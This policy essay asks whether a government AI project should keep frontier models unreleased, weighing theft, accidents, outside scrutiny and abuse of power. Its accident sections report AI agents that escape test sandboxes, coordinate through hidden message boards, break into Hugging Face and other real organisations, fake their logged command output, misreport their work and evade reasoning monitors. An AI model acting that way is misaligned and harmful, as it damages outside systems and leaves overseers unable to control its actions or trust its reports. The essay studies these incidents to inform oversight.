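Forethought concludes that a single project's effect on theft is unclear, and that such a project is more likely to stop dangerous models from spreading widely than to stop China from stealing them. This seems right, because criminals will mostly give up when a target becomes too difficult, but a rival state that fears losing a race may try harder. Better security would still lower the leak rate in the earlier estimate of harm averted.

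### The atomic spies

The Manhattan Project had nearly everything that supporters of a state AI project want, including remote sites, armed guards, censored mail, background checks and rules against discussing work with outsiders. Soviet intelligence penetrated it anyway. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, an American physicist there, separately supplied information that helped Soviet scientists check that what they had was genuine.

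The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the American design, in August 1949. Historians often estimate that espionage saved it one or two years. Some also think that having the bomb made Stalin more willing to approve North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. American and British investigators did not identify Fuchs until 1949, after codebreakers deciphered some old Soviet messages, so the US government had overestimated for more than four years how well it had kept the bomb secret. Fuchs confessed in January 1950.

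The case illustrates the danger from insiders. Fuchs and Hall were authorized to work at Los Alamos, and both acted mainly from political conviction, which is hard to detect by checking for debts or a criminal record. Open discussion at the laboratory also helped them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted scientists to know only what their jobs required, but Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, argued successfully for open discussion because it would solve problems faster. An AI project would face the same choice between restricting knowledge and speeding up research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make dividing up knowledge the central principle for protecting methods, but expect the strictest versions to seriously hinder research.

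Secrecy can reveal the existence of a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. If leading AI researchers suddenly disappeared into a government site, foreign intelligence services could easily infer why.

The comparison with Los Alamos works better for methods than for weights, because a thief can use stolen weights without uranium or reactors. But weights are harder to smuggle out, since nobody can memorise several terabytes, whereas Fuchs could carry the most important ideas in his head. An AI project might therefore protect its weights better than Los Alamos protected its design, but still lose its methods in much the same way.

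### The stolen exploit behind WannaCry

The US National Security Agency (NSA) lost a secret more recently, and the loss harmed outsiders. The agency had found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and written an exploit for it, later known as EternalBlue, which it reportedly used for about five years without telling Microsoft. On 14 April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. No one has publicly proven who the group is or how it got the agency's tools. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

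Four weeks later, the WannaCry attack used the exploit to spread between computers, locking files and demanding payment. RAND puts the total at 200,000 infected computers in 150 countries. The attack disrupted at least a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, and some hospitals had to turn patients away. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. In June another attack, NotPetya, used the same exploit along with other methods and caused damage estimated at more than $10 billion.

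This case is closer than the atomic bomb to what withholding is meant to prevent. The NSA kept a dangerous digital capability for its own use and lost control of it, and other people then used it against hospitals and businesses. This happened even though the NSA's staff had clearances and its security was far stricter than an ordinary company's. By keeping the flaw secret, the agency had also left everyone else undefended for years.

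EternalBlue, however, was small enough to email, and a criminal could use it on an ordinary computer. Stolen frontier weights are far larger and require expensive hardware, so fewer people could use them, at least at first. But a stolen model could do more lasting damage, because it could keep finding new flaws after old ones were patched, whereas EternalBlue was useless against machines with the Windows patch.

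The closest match to EternalBlue may be a withheld model's output. If officials used a model to collect hundreds of unrepaired software flaws for espionage, the list would be a tiny file that many analysts and contractors might need to see. Someone could steal it without access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues rightly include a model's outputs among the things to protect, but telling software makers about the flaws would be safer, because a thief gains little from a list of flaws that engineers have already fixed.

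## Can a model cause accidents without being released?

A withheld model can do damage even if nobody steals it, because its developer keeps running it. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during an internal test, and OpenAI had never planned to release the model mainly responsible. The evidence on such accidents is fairly detailed, since OpenAI and Anthropic both published long accounts, but it all comes from companies. Claims about what a state project would do differently rest on inference and untried proposals.

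### How an unreleased model acts

Developers often run a model as an agent, starting in training. An agent works towards a goal over many steps, issuing commands and using tools such as a web browser. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a vast number of tasks, and an automatic grader rewards success, which makes the same behaviour more likely next time. Tasks that need a computer take place in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine that limits what the agent can reach. If the sandbox has a flaw, a model still in training can escape, and if escaping earns the reward, training makes it more likely to escape again.

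By 8 May, an agent in training at OpenAI had attacked a shared service that supplied software to training sandboxes, because its own sandbox blocked the online files it needed to fill in a spreadsheet. The attack failed, but by 26 May other agents had reached the internet through the same service, according to OpenAI.

Testing is risky because developers want to know the most a model could do, so they test its hacking skills with many of the usual safeguards switched off. Everyday internal use is also risky because an agent may have permission to change real systems. Hastings-Woodhouse also considers more extreme possibilities, such as a model that copies its own weights to an outside computer before training ends, or one that manipulates the people supervising it.

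### The Hugging Face attack

On 8 July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret code. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an internal research model of similar size, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The agents were supposed to work offline and separately. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave each other messages in the software service. They then used a previously unknown flaw in that service to get onto the internet.

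*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let the three investigators, who came from the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research, examine its records on site.

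Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes, but they expected the grader to check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face, where developers share models and data, in the hope of finding clues about the grader. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that hacking a real company was outside their task. A few of these refused to take part, but others carried on, in one case because another agent had sent a message telling it to go ahead.

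Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords for several of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used exposed accounts at four other services, according to OpenAI (2026). Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The company found no sign that the agents had altered any public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, though the agents had gained the ability to change its private source code.

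Hugging Face contained the intrusion, but Wijk and colleagues attribute a large drop in activity on 12 July to many agents reaching the end of their runs and the rest finding nothing useful about the grader. Agents with a more destructive goal might have kept going and done much more damage.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 19 July OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network, where agents had already gained administrator access to a research cluster. It connected the two events the next day. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI publicly admitted its models' involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement.

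OpenAI could have caught the problem much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led security staff to an earlier ExploitGym run, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity took down the software service. OpenAI fixed the faults it knew about and resumed its hacking tests three days later.

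One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been on limited release since 26 June, but the copies in the test lacked the safeguards that customers' copies have. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the software and instructions OpenAI uses for ChatGPT can reduce a model's tendency to break into other systems during this test more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had also not switched on monitoring of the agents' written reasoning for the test, which would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI checked these safeguards afterwards, knowing what to look for, so they might have worked less well in July.

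The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions for almost two weeks, mainly because the company did not understand what they were doing. Once it did, staff stopped the test within about a day and later locked away the research model's weights. This was not a full loss of control, because OpenAI could still stop the agents.

### Anthropic's breaches and later incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems. The earliest cases dated from April. All six runs were hacking tests in environments that the security company Irregular had supplied. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

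| Model | Availability by July 2026 | What happened | When signs suggested the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | On general sale | In four runs, it attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of data | It continued |
| Mythos 5 | Vetted partners only | It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems and exposed a security company's passwords | It concluded that it was still in a simulation |
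| Internal test model | Unreleased | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped |

Anthropic's account doesn't match each run to the model's release date, so Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 may have done this before or after outsiders could use them. The two organisations Anthropic initially reached had not noticed anything and might never have found out without the review.

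Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. That seems fair for the unintended internet connection but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which identified the system as real in all four runs but did not stop. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic rightly warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases.

In September an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions during training. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the company stopped the affected run and temporarily halted training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools. The article mentions no harm to outsiders. It describes the model only as one of OpenAI's advanced ones, so it is unclear whether customers already had it.

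OpenAI kept finding more cases as it reviewed past activity. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists break-ins at Australia's public health insurance system and a German programming forum, and says agents also targeted the websites of two US government bodies. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) attributes the Australian break-in to an experimental model.

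### What shelving GPT-6.1 Astra stopped

OpenAI planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, but dropped the plan in late September because internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. The model sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the task it had permission for. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks. Persistence is useful to customers, but it also contributed to the July attack.

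The decision kept this version from ChatGPT's users, who might have connected it to their email or company files. Engadget reports that OpenAI will still use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. The first and largest stage of training produces a base model, which developers can train further into several different finished models.

Keeping the base model may be reasonable. OpenAI says later training shapes much of a model's behaviour, so the fault may lie there. But when OpenAI announced the decision, it had not yet investigated the cause, and it planned to fix the problem with more reinforcement learning, the stage at which its agents had first found a way onto the internet in May. Temporarily halting work with tools probably did more to prevent accidents inside the company than cancelling the launch did.

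Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. The planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra therefore gave OpenAI a reason to hold the model to a stricter standard. A state project that released nothing would not have that reason, and would have to apply an equally strict standard to internal use.

### How a state project might change the risk

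A state project would have no product launches to prepare for, so it could spend longer on each test. This might help, but launch deadlines don't obviously explain the July attack, because OpenAI had no plans to sell the model that did most of the damage. A government's power to halt work could matter more. OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack, and says this caused significant costs and delays. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to competitors, whereas a government could order all domestic frontier work to stop at once.

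Stronger facilities would also help. If the sandboxes had been in a building with no internet connection, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face by the route they used. But the researchers interviewed for Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone can prevent such incidents as agents become more capable. Anthropic's breaches happened even though nobody had meant to connect those tests to the internet, and a state project with dozens of contractors could easily have the same kind of misunderstanding. Isolation also would not protect the systems inside the building, which in a state project might hold military plans.

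Some government work would be more dangerous than anything a company sells. A military model that attacks foreign networks has to connect to them, and safeguards that block hacking would get in its way. If officials told it to disable an arms supplier's computers, it might attack a foreign hospital with a similar name by mistake. Opus 4.7 made much the same mistake in a test. The hospital's government might not believe that the attack was an accident.

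Officials can also rush a model into use when there is no launch date to meet. In a crisis, a minister might demand to use a model that engineers consider unready. Hastings-Woodhouse expects a government project to face pressure to accept some risk of catastrophe when tests are inconclusive and its leaders fear falling behind an adversary.

Secrecy between teams is another danger. The OpenAI leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although colleagues had seen signs of it in May. A project that divides up knowledge to guard against spies would make such gaps in knowledge more likely. It might also hesitate to contact a victim such as Hugging Face, since doing so would reveal what it had been testing. OpenAI confirmed its role only after the two companies compared the stolen passwords.

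### A safety design for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety measures for a centralised US government project and warns that a careless or insecure project could damage national security more than leaving things as they are. The July attack is one way to judge how well these measures might work.

The first measure is better reporting. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increased the computing used in training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. Urgent warnings would go through a channel like CRITIC, a US system for intelligence alerts. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who thought a decision was unsafe could challenge it anonymously before a panel, with legal protection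 from retaliation. Rules like these might have brought the warning signs of late May to the people who needed to see them.

Second, any member of the technical staff could have a training run halted immediately through a designated colleague, who would avoid contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. A longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior officials, partly to limit sabotage by someone who only pretended to be worried. This power would have been less useful at OpenAI on 27 June, when staff decided against stopping the test because they had not grasped the danger. OpenAI has since addressed this problem more directly with a rule that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

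The pause rules also include checkpoints before and after the main stage of training, before internal use, and before a model receives new permissions. At each one, the team would have to present a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that it is safe to continue. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody may be able to make a watertight case for very advanced models, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. The break-ins at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's tests happened while the companies were gathering the kind of evidence a safety case needs, so the checkpoints would have to cover dangerous tests as well as everyday use.

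A board of civilian technical experts would decide whether the project could pass each checkpoint, and the most important decisions would need a supermajority. The board would judge only technical safety and leave strategy to others. Congress would make the board's decisions binding. By contrast, the Department of Energy can reject recommendations from the board that oversees US nuclear weapons facilities.

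Under the fourth measure, auditors, perhaps led by a special inspector general, would examine whether the project followed its rules and whether those rules worked. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people who want to continue would not also measure the risk. A smaller experiment could still escape attention, because Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to concentrate on the project's largest models. The model most responsible for the July incident was a research prototype that few of OpenAI's staff used.

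Under two other measures, a geopolitics division would follow foreign rivals' progress and prepare for emergencies such as stolen weights, and researchers at a national laboratory would develop ways to verify treaties that limit AI development. Such treaties could make it easier to stop when continuing looks dangerous. The final measure limits what AI systems may do when they help build their successors, with closer supervision as they speed up the work. This is directly relevant to accidents because fast automated research would leave people less time to notice a mistake.

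This design is more demanding than anything OpenAI had in place in July. It also relies on the government to restrain itself. A president who wanted quick results could nominate compliant board members or press Congress to weaken the board's powers.

### Which accidents would non-release prevent?

Withholding a model reliably prevents accidents that would happen when customers use it. A model can't exceed its permissions on a hospital's computers if the hospital has no access to it, and if the weights aren't published, there are no outside copies that the developer can't switch off. These benefits matter because customers would connect a popular model to far more systems than its developer could.

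A model that is never released can still cause accidents during training, testing and internal use. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three breaches all happened during tests, and the September incident happened in training. Contractors' test environments are also a source of risk. In a state project, ministries and armed forces might also give agents access to their own networks.

Having fewer users doesn't guarantee fewer accidents if those users have weaker safeguards. If OpenAI's hundredfold difference applied generally, 10,000 unprotected runs would be as likely to cause a break-in as a million protected ones. OpenAI measured the difference on a single hacking test, so it may be much smaller for ordinary work. A state project could still reduce its risk by applying a public product's monitoring and safeguards to its own staff, except for the few teams that need them switched off.

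## What is lost when outsiders cannot examine the model?

Outsiders find a model's faults by using it, testing it with the developer's permission, reading published research, and hearing from the people who built it. Withholding a model ends public use, and classifying the project would probably restrict the other three. The evidence on what would be lost comes from recent incidents at companies and at a UK government testing body, the wording of three transparency laws, and older secret state programmes.

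### Four kinds of visibility

Public use often reveals faults that developers did not think to test for. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and praised obviously bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had passed automated tests and a trial with a small number of users, although it had felt slightly off to some expert testers. A classified project could easily miss a fault like this because it would have fewer users with less varied problems, and ministers may not think to report flattery as a fault.

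Independent testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI ran it through a simulated security test that prohibited attacking outside software. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra still completed a supply-chain attack, which slips malicious code into software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra often asked for permission first, and sometimes took an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as a yes. AISI ran the tests without the filters that normally block hacking, and Astra may have noticed that it was in a simulation, so these percentages do not predict how often it would carry out such attacks in ordinary use.

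A state project could have found this too, because AISI is a government body. So is CAISI, which found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI first thought attackers could not exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time.

If a model were developed in a classified project, the public would be less likely to be warned about what it can do. On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had spent five months building. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations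 to revisit their risk assessments. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists weaknesses AISI admitted in the test, including the absence of human defenders and a misconfigured router that gave the models a better starting position than intended. If the result had been secret, the intelligence agencies might have acted on it, but a water company would not have known to, and outside specialists could not have judged how much the router mattered.

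When one developer publishes a fault, others also look for it in their own models. OpenAI's announcement in July led Anthropic to search its records, where it found break-ins by its own models. AISI also concluded from its Astra tests that information about past incidents helps evaluators assess new models. Companies could not learn from a classified project's accidents, though the project could still read what they publish. If it were the only frontier project in the country, it would have no domestic rivals' reports to learn from either.

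Companies do publish some unwelcome results. OpenAI has reported that Astra-class models could evade monitoring of their written reasoning when testers told them to. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and risks, the company added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. Outside researchers can use such admissions to decide what to test next.

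Staff can reveal problems that no outsider would know to ask about. When investigators visited OpenAI in July and August 2026, several researchers told them that its models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. In November the press reported fears among Anthropic and OpenAI employees about their companies' unreleased models. An employee of a classified US project could go to prison for telling a journalist such things, so staff would have to raise these concerns through official channels.

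### What METR's investigation could and could not see

METR's investigation at OpenAI was an unusually detailed outside examination of an accident involving an unreleased model. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, including one that the company had added. They planned to spend two days on site at the end of July but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice in August to fill gaps in the evidence. At first they had about 285 records of agents' runs, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196. They also interviewed nine researchers and used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

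In about 7% of the records, agents had faked the output of some of their commands, using a technique they shared on the message board. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments, but they show that a project cannot assume its own logs accurately record what its agents did. This is important for any later inquiry, including one inside a government.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except the scope and terms of the inquiry. The investigators noted that, unless they indicated otherwise, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They could not run the internal research model, which OpenAI had restricted access to after the attack. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked, and how well OpenAI had responded. Those answers would probably help most in preventing another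 attack. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation requires being able to run every model involved and search the training data.

Many of the records were extremely long, so Wijk and colleagues left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that the model had misled them.

They also worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and acknowledged that this influenced their judgement as they drafted it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes similar compromises. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, but any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR also held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor central. The exercise was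 still useful. Months before OpenAI's agents organised their attack, METR warned that internal agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission.

A state project could give cleared investigators much more than this, including the model itself and the power to compel answers. But the state would decide what they could publish, and METR's influence depends partly on other companies and researchers being able to read its reports.

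### The case against secret development

Stix and colleagues think secrecy becomes most dangerous when AI systems do the research that improves AI. The leading developer can then extend its lead, and has a growing incentive to stop selling its best models and hide its progress from rivals. Outsiders would no longer learn about new capabilities from product releases. The developer might not notice a system covertly pursuing its own goals, and a small group might gain enough power to undermine democracy without the public noticing. Stix and colleagues point out that other dangerous industries face controls before they sell anything, such as limits on access at laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

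The proposed remedy falls well short of full openness. Companies would tell selected people, including government agencies, what their internal systems can do and how they keep them safe. This works less well for a state project, because the agencies that should check the developer would belong to the same government as the developer.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, criticises government involvement more directly in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expects the first AGI to be kept secret for some months. A few dozen people would have to work out whether to trust it, and a similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. The leaders and officials would hesitate to consult many outside experts, because any of them could leak the secret. They would also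 have a motive to believe their own safety methods had worked.

His most striking argument is that involving the government could leave whistleblowers without the authority most able to act on their warnings. If a company hides a dangerous system from the president, an employee who reports it might get the project shut down. But if the president already supports the project, his first thought may be that the employee is a traitor. Congress and the courts would remain, but they might not know the project existed.

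Kokotajlo used to think openness would make the race to AGI worse. He now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway, and China to learn the main facts through spying. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which was hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The comparison is slightly inexact, since a few congressional leaders were briefed in 1944, but most members voted for the money without knowing its purpose.

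He proposes a compromise in which developers would keep the weights secret but publish what their models can do and why they think the models are safe. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model in internal use. He thinks this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem, though he is not confident in any particular set of policies.

Security is the main difficulty with outside access. METR (2026) disclosed two near misses. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used credits worth about $600,000 over three weeks. In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's systems while a bug could have exposed some data from non-public models. METR believes that nobody accessed any sensitive data. If one specialist organisation had two such incidents in three months, a scheme with 10,000 researchers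 would probably have many more. However, an intruder would get only monitored use of a model, not its weights.

### Which transparency laws would apply?

Existing transparency laws would do little to help outsiders examine a state project. The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. But if a government built a system for its intelligence service and later used it to assess benefit claims, the Act could apply to the second use.

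The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Public authorities can count as developers. But these duties generally begin when a developer puts a model on the EU market, which the owner of a withheld model would not do.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further into companies' internal work. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes a pattern in which obligations mostly begin at release, and the summary requirement is an exception. New York's RAISE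 Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will impose broadly similar duties on large developers and give them 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Neither state could enforce these duties against a federal project, because US states generally cannot regulate the federal government without Congress's consent. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal activity.

| Duty | Private developer | Classified US government project |
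|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes, if large enough | No |
| Report safety incidents to California or New York | Yes, if the law covers it | No |
| Report risks from internal use to California | Yes, if large enough | No |
| Protect staff who report dangers | Yes, under California law | Only under federal rules, which do not protect leaks of classified information to the press |
| Assess and report serious risks in the EU | Yes, for the most powerful models on the EU market | No, if the model stays off that market |

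A private company working for the government would fall between the two columns. California lets developers remove material from published documents to protect national security, and federal secrecy law would override a conflicting state requirement. Soft nationalisation could therefore reduce what the public learns even if the company stayed privately owned.

Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 laws and bills and found that the word "deploy" could usually cover internal use. Reading it that way might help regulators apply the rules to a company's unreleased models, but it would not remove an exemption for national security. Congress would have to write separate duties for a federal project, ideally before the project began.

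### Can oversight inside government replace public scrutiny?

Supporters of a state project can fairly reply that companies hide things too. On the day OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack, Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* what the company still had not disclosed. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had threatened to take away departing employees' shares unless they promised never to criticise it. OpenAI then dropped the policy. Even AISI gets access to companies' models only under voluntary agreements, according to Country News.

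A government that owned the project could order engineers to hand over the weights, training data and records of every test, without having to negotiate over seven questions. It could also place cleared evaluators in the building from the first day. Its overseers might well find the project easier to understand than METR found OpenAI.

Government bodies can also be open about their own mistakes. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to vouch for it, but the project's maintainer refused the code. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour and published its account on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily. It planned an independent review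 with METR and published an update on its security changes on 1 October.

This good record is weak evidence about a classified project, because AISI exists partly to inform the public and GitHub users had already seen what the agent was doing. The case also shows that expert evaluators can cause accidents. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July.

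Inspectors general, who investigate US government departments from within, have a more mixed record on secret programmes. In 2002 three former NSA employees and a congressional aide complained to the Defense Department's inspector general about an expensive surveillance system called Trailblazer. The inspector general's report supported much of their criticism, but the public did not see even a redacted version until 2011. In the meantime, FBI agents searched the complainants' homes during a leak investigation. Thomas Drake, an NSA official who had helped the inquiry, was charged with ten felonies, which prosecutors dropped in return for a guilty plea to a misdemeanour.

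Inspectors general can also lose their jobs. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the notice required by law. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

Congressional committees can uncover a great deal, but they work slowly. The CIA began its secret detention and interrogation programme in 2002 and did not brief the full Senate Intelligence Committee until 2006. The committee published the summary of its investigation in December 2014, after CIA staff had improperly searched a computer system its investigators were using. The committee concluded that the agency had repeatedly given inaccurate information to Congress and the White House. If a similar inquiry into an AI project took as long, the project would have replaced the model many times before the findings came out.

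These bodies did find serious wrongdoing, so a state project would be safer with them. However, they depended on the executive branch for documents and often for permission to publish. The anonymous dissent channel that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would give staff a stronger position, and the law could protect anyone who reasonably believed that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Neither measure would help much if the officials receiving the warning had already decided to go ahead.

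### The Sverdlovsk anthrax release

On 2 April 1979 a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died. The laboratory was part of a biological weapons programme that broke a treaty the Soviet Union had signed, so admitting the accident would have exposed the programme.

Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Local doctors had to work out what was killing their patients and did not identify anthrax until more than a week after the release. In 1988 Soviet health officials presented the meat explanation to American scientists. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, found it plausible, but he had seen only the evidence the officials chose to show.

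Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in May 1992, 13 years after the accident, that the military was responsible. Two local pathologists had secretly kept tissue samples and notes, which indicated that victims had breathed in the spores. Meselson led a team to the city and found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The team's findings, published in 1994, reversed Meselson's earlier view.

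An AI accident could be even easier to blame on someone else. If a state project's AI agents broke into a foreign hospital, officials could blame criminals, and the hospital might have no way to prove otherwise. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI checked its own systems.

A democracy has more people who can challenge an official explanation, including journalists, opposition politicians and judges. In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died near the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The Army denied responsibility, but within about a week a Utah senator released a document confirming that it had tested nerve agent there just before the deaths. The Army compensated the rancher without formally accepting blame.

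Democratic governments can still keep a secret longer than the Soviet Union did at Sverdlovsk. In December 1949 the US government released radioactive iodine from its Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State as part of an intelligence experiment. People living nearby did not learn of it until 1986, after journalists and campaigners had pressed for the records. Unlike the dead sheep at Dugway, the iodine was invisible, and many faults in a withheld model would be just as hard for outsiders to notice.

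## Does sole state access make abuse of power more likely?

Sole state access to frontier AI would probably make abuse of power more likely. Officials could use it to do the work of many people whose cooperation they now need, while anyone who wanted to resist them wouldn't have it. The increase may be smaller than this suggests, because companies that keep their best models to themselves also have exclusive access. Nobody is known to have seized power with AI's help, so the evidence is mostly argument and older political history, plus two episodes from 2026 involving the US government and Anthropic.

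### Why rulers need other people

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force, and within about three hours enough lawmakers had entered the building to vote against martial law. Yoon lifted it before dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it gave some of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders passively.

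Less visible abuses, such as mass surveillance, have also required many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and even more informers. Much of their work was listening to calls, reading letters and writing reports, which AI models can increasingly do.

A plot also becomes harder to hide as it grows. Suppose each person involved has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that none of *n* people exposes it is 0.99^*n*, which is 90% for 10 people, 37% for 100 and less than 0.01% for 1,000. Real plots stay secret more often than this, because people who see their colleagues obeying tend to obey too. But if AI could do the work of 990 of those 1,000 people, the plot would have a good chance of staying secret.

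Leaders' need for many people's cooperation protects against abuse of power, but AI could remove this protection in stages. At first, officials might use it to sift intercepted messages, so that fewer analysts knew whom the government was watching. Later it might replace most of the engineers who run the model, and eventually some of the soldiers. At each stage the leaders would need fewer people and could choose the remaining ones for their loyalty.

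Withholding the model weakens groups that could expose or resist government abuse. With a model as good as the government's, a newspaper could search leaked records for signs of illegal surveillance, and an opposition party could fix security flaws in its computers before the government exploited them. Without one, they would have to rely on an older model while the government used its best.

The delay therefore helps officials as well as potential victims of crime, because neither criminals nor people who might resist the government have a model equal to the state's. The measured lag in hacking is four to seven months, which may be too short to take over a country but long enough to interfere with an election. The state's lead could last much longer if all the leading states withheld their models.

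Releasing a model publicly would still not give the public and the state equal access. Fable 5's public users faced stricter safeguards than the vetted partners who used Mythos 5, and a government that buys models can often negotiate looser terms than a newspaper can.

### Loyal AI, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

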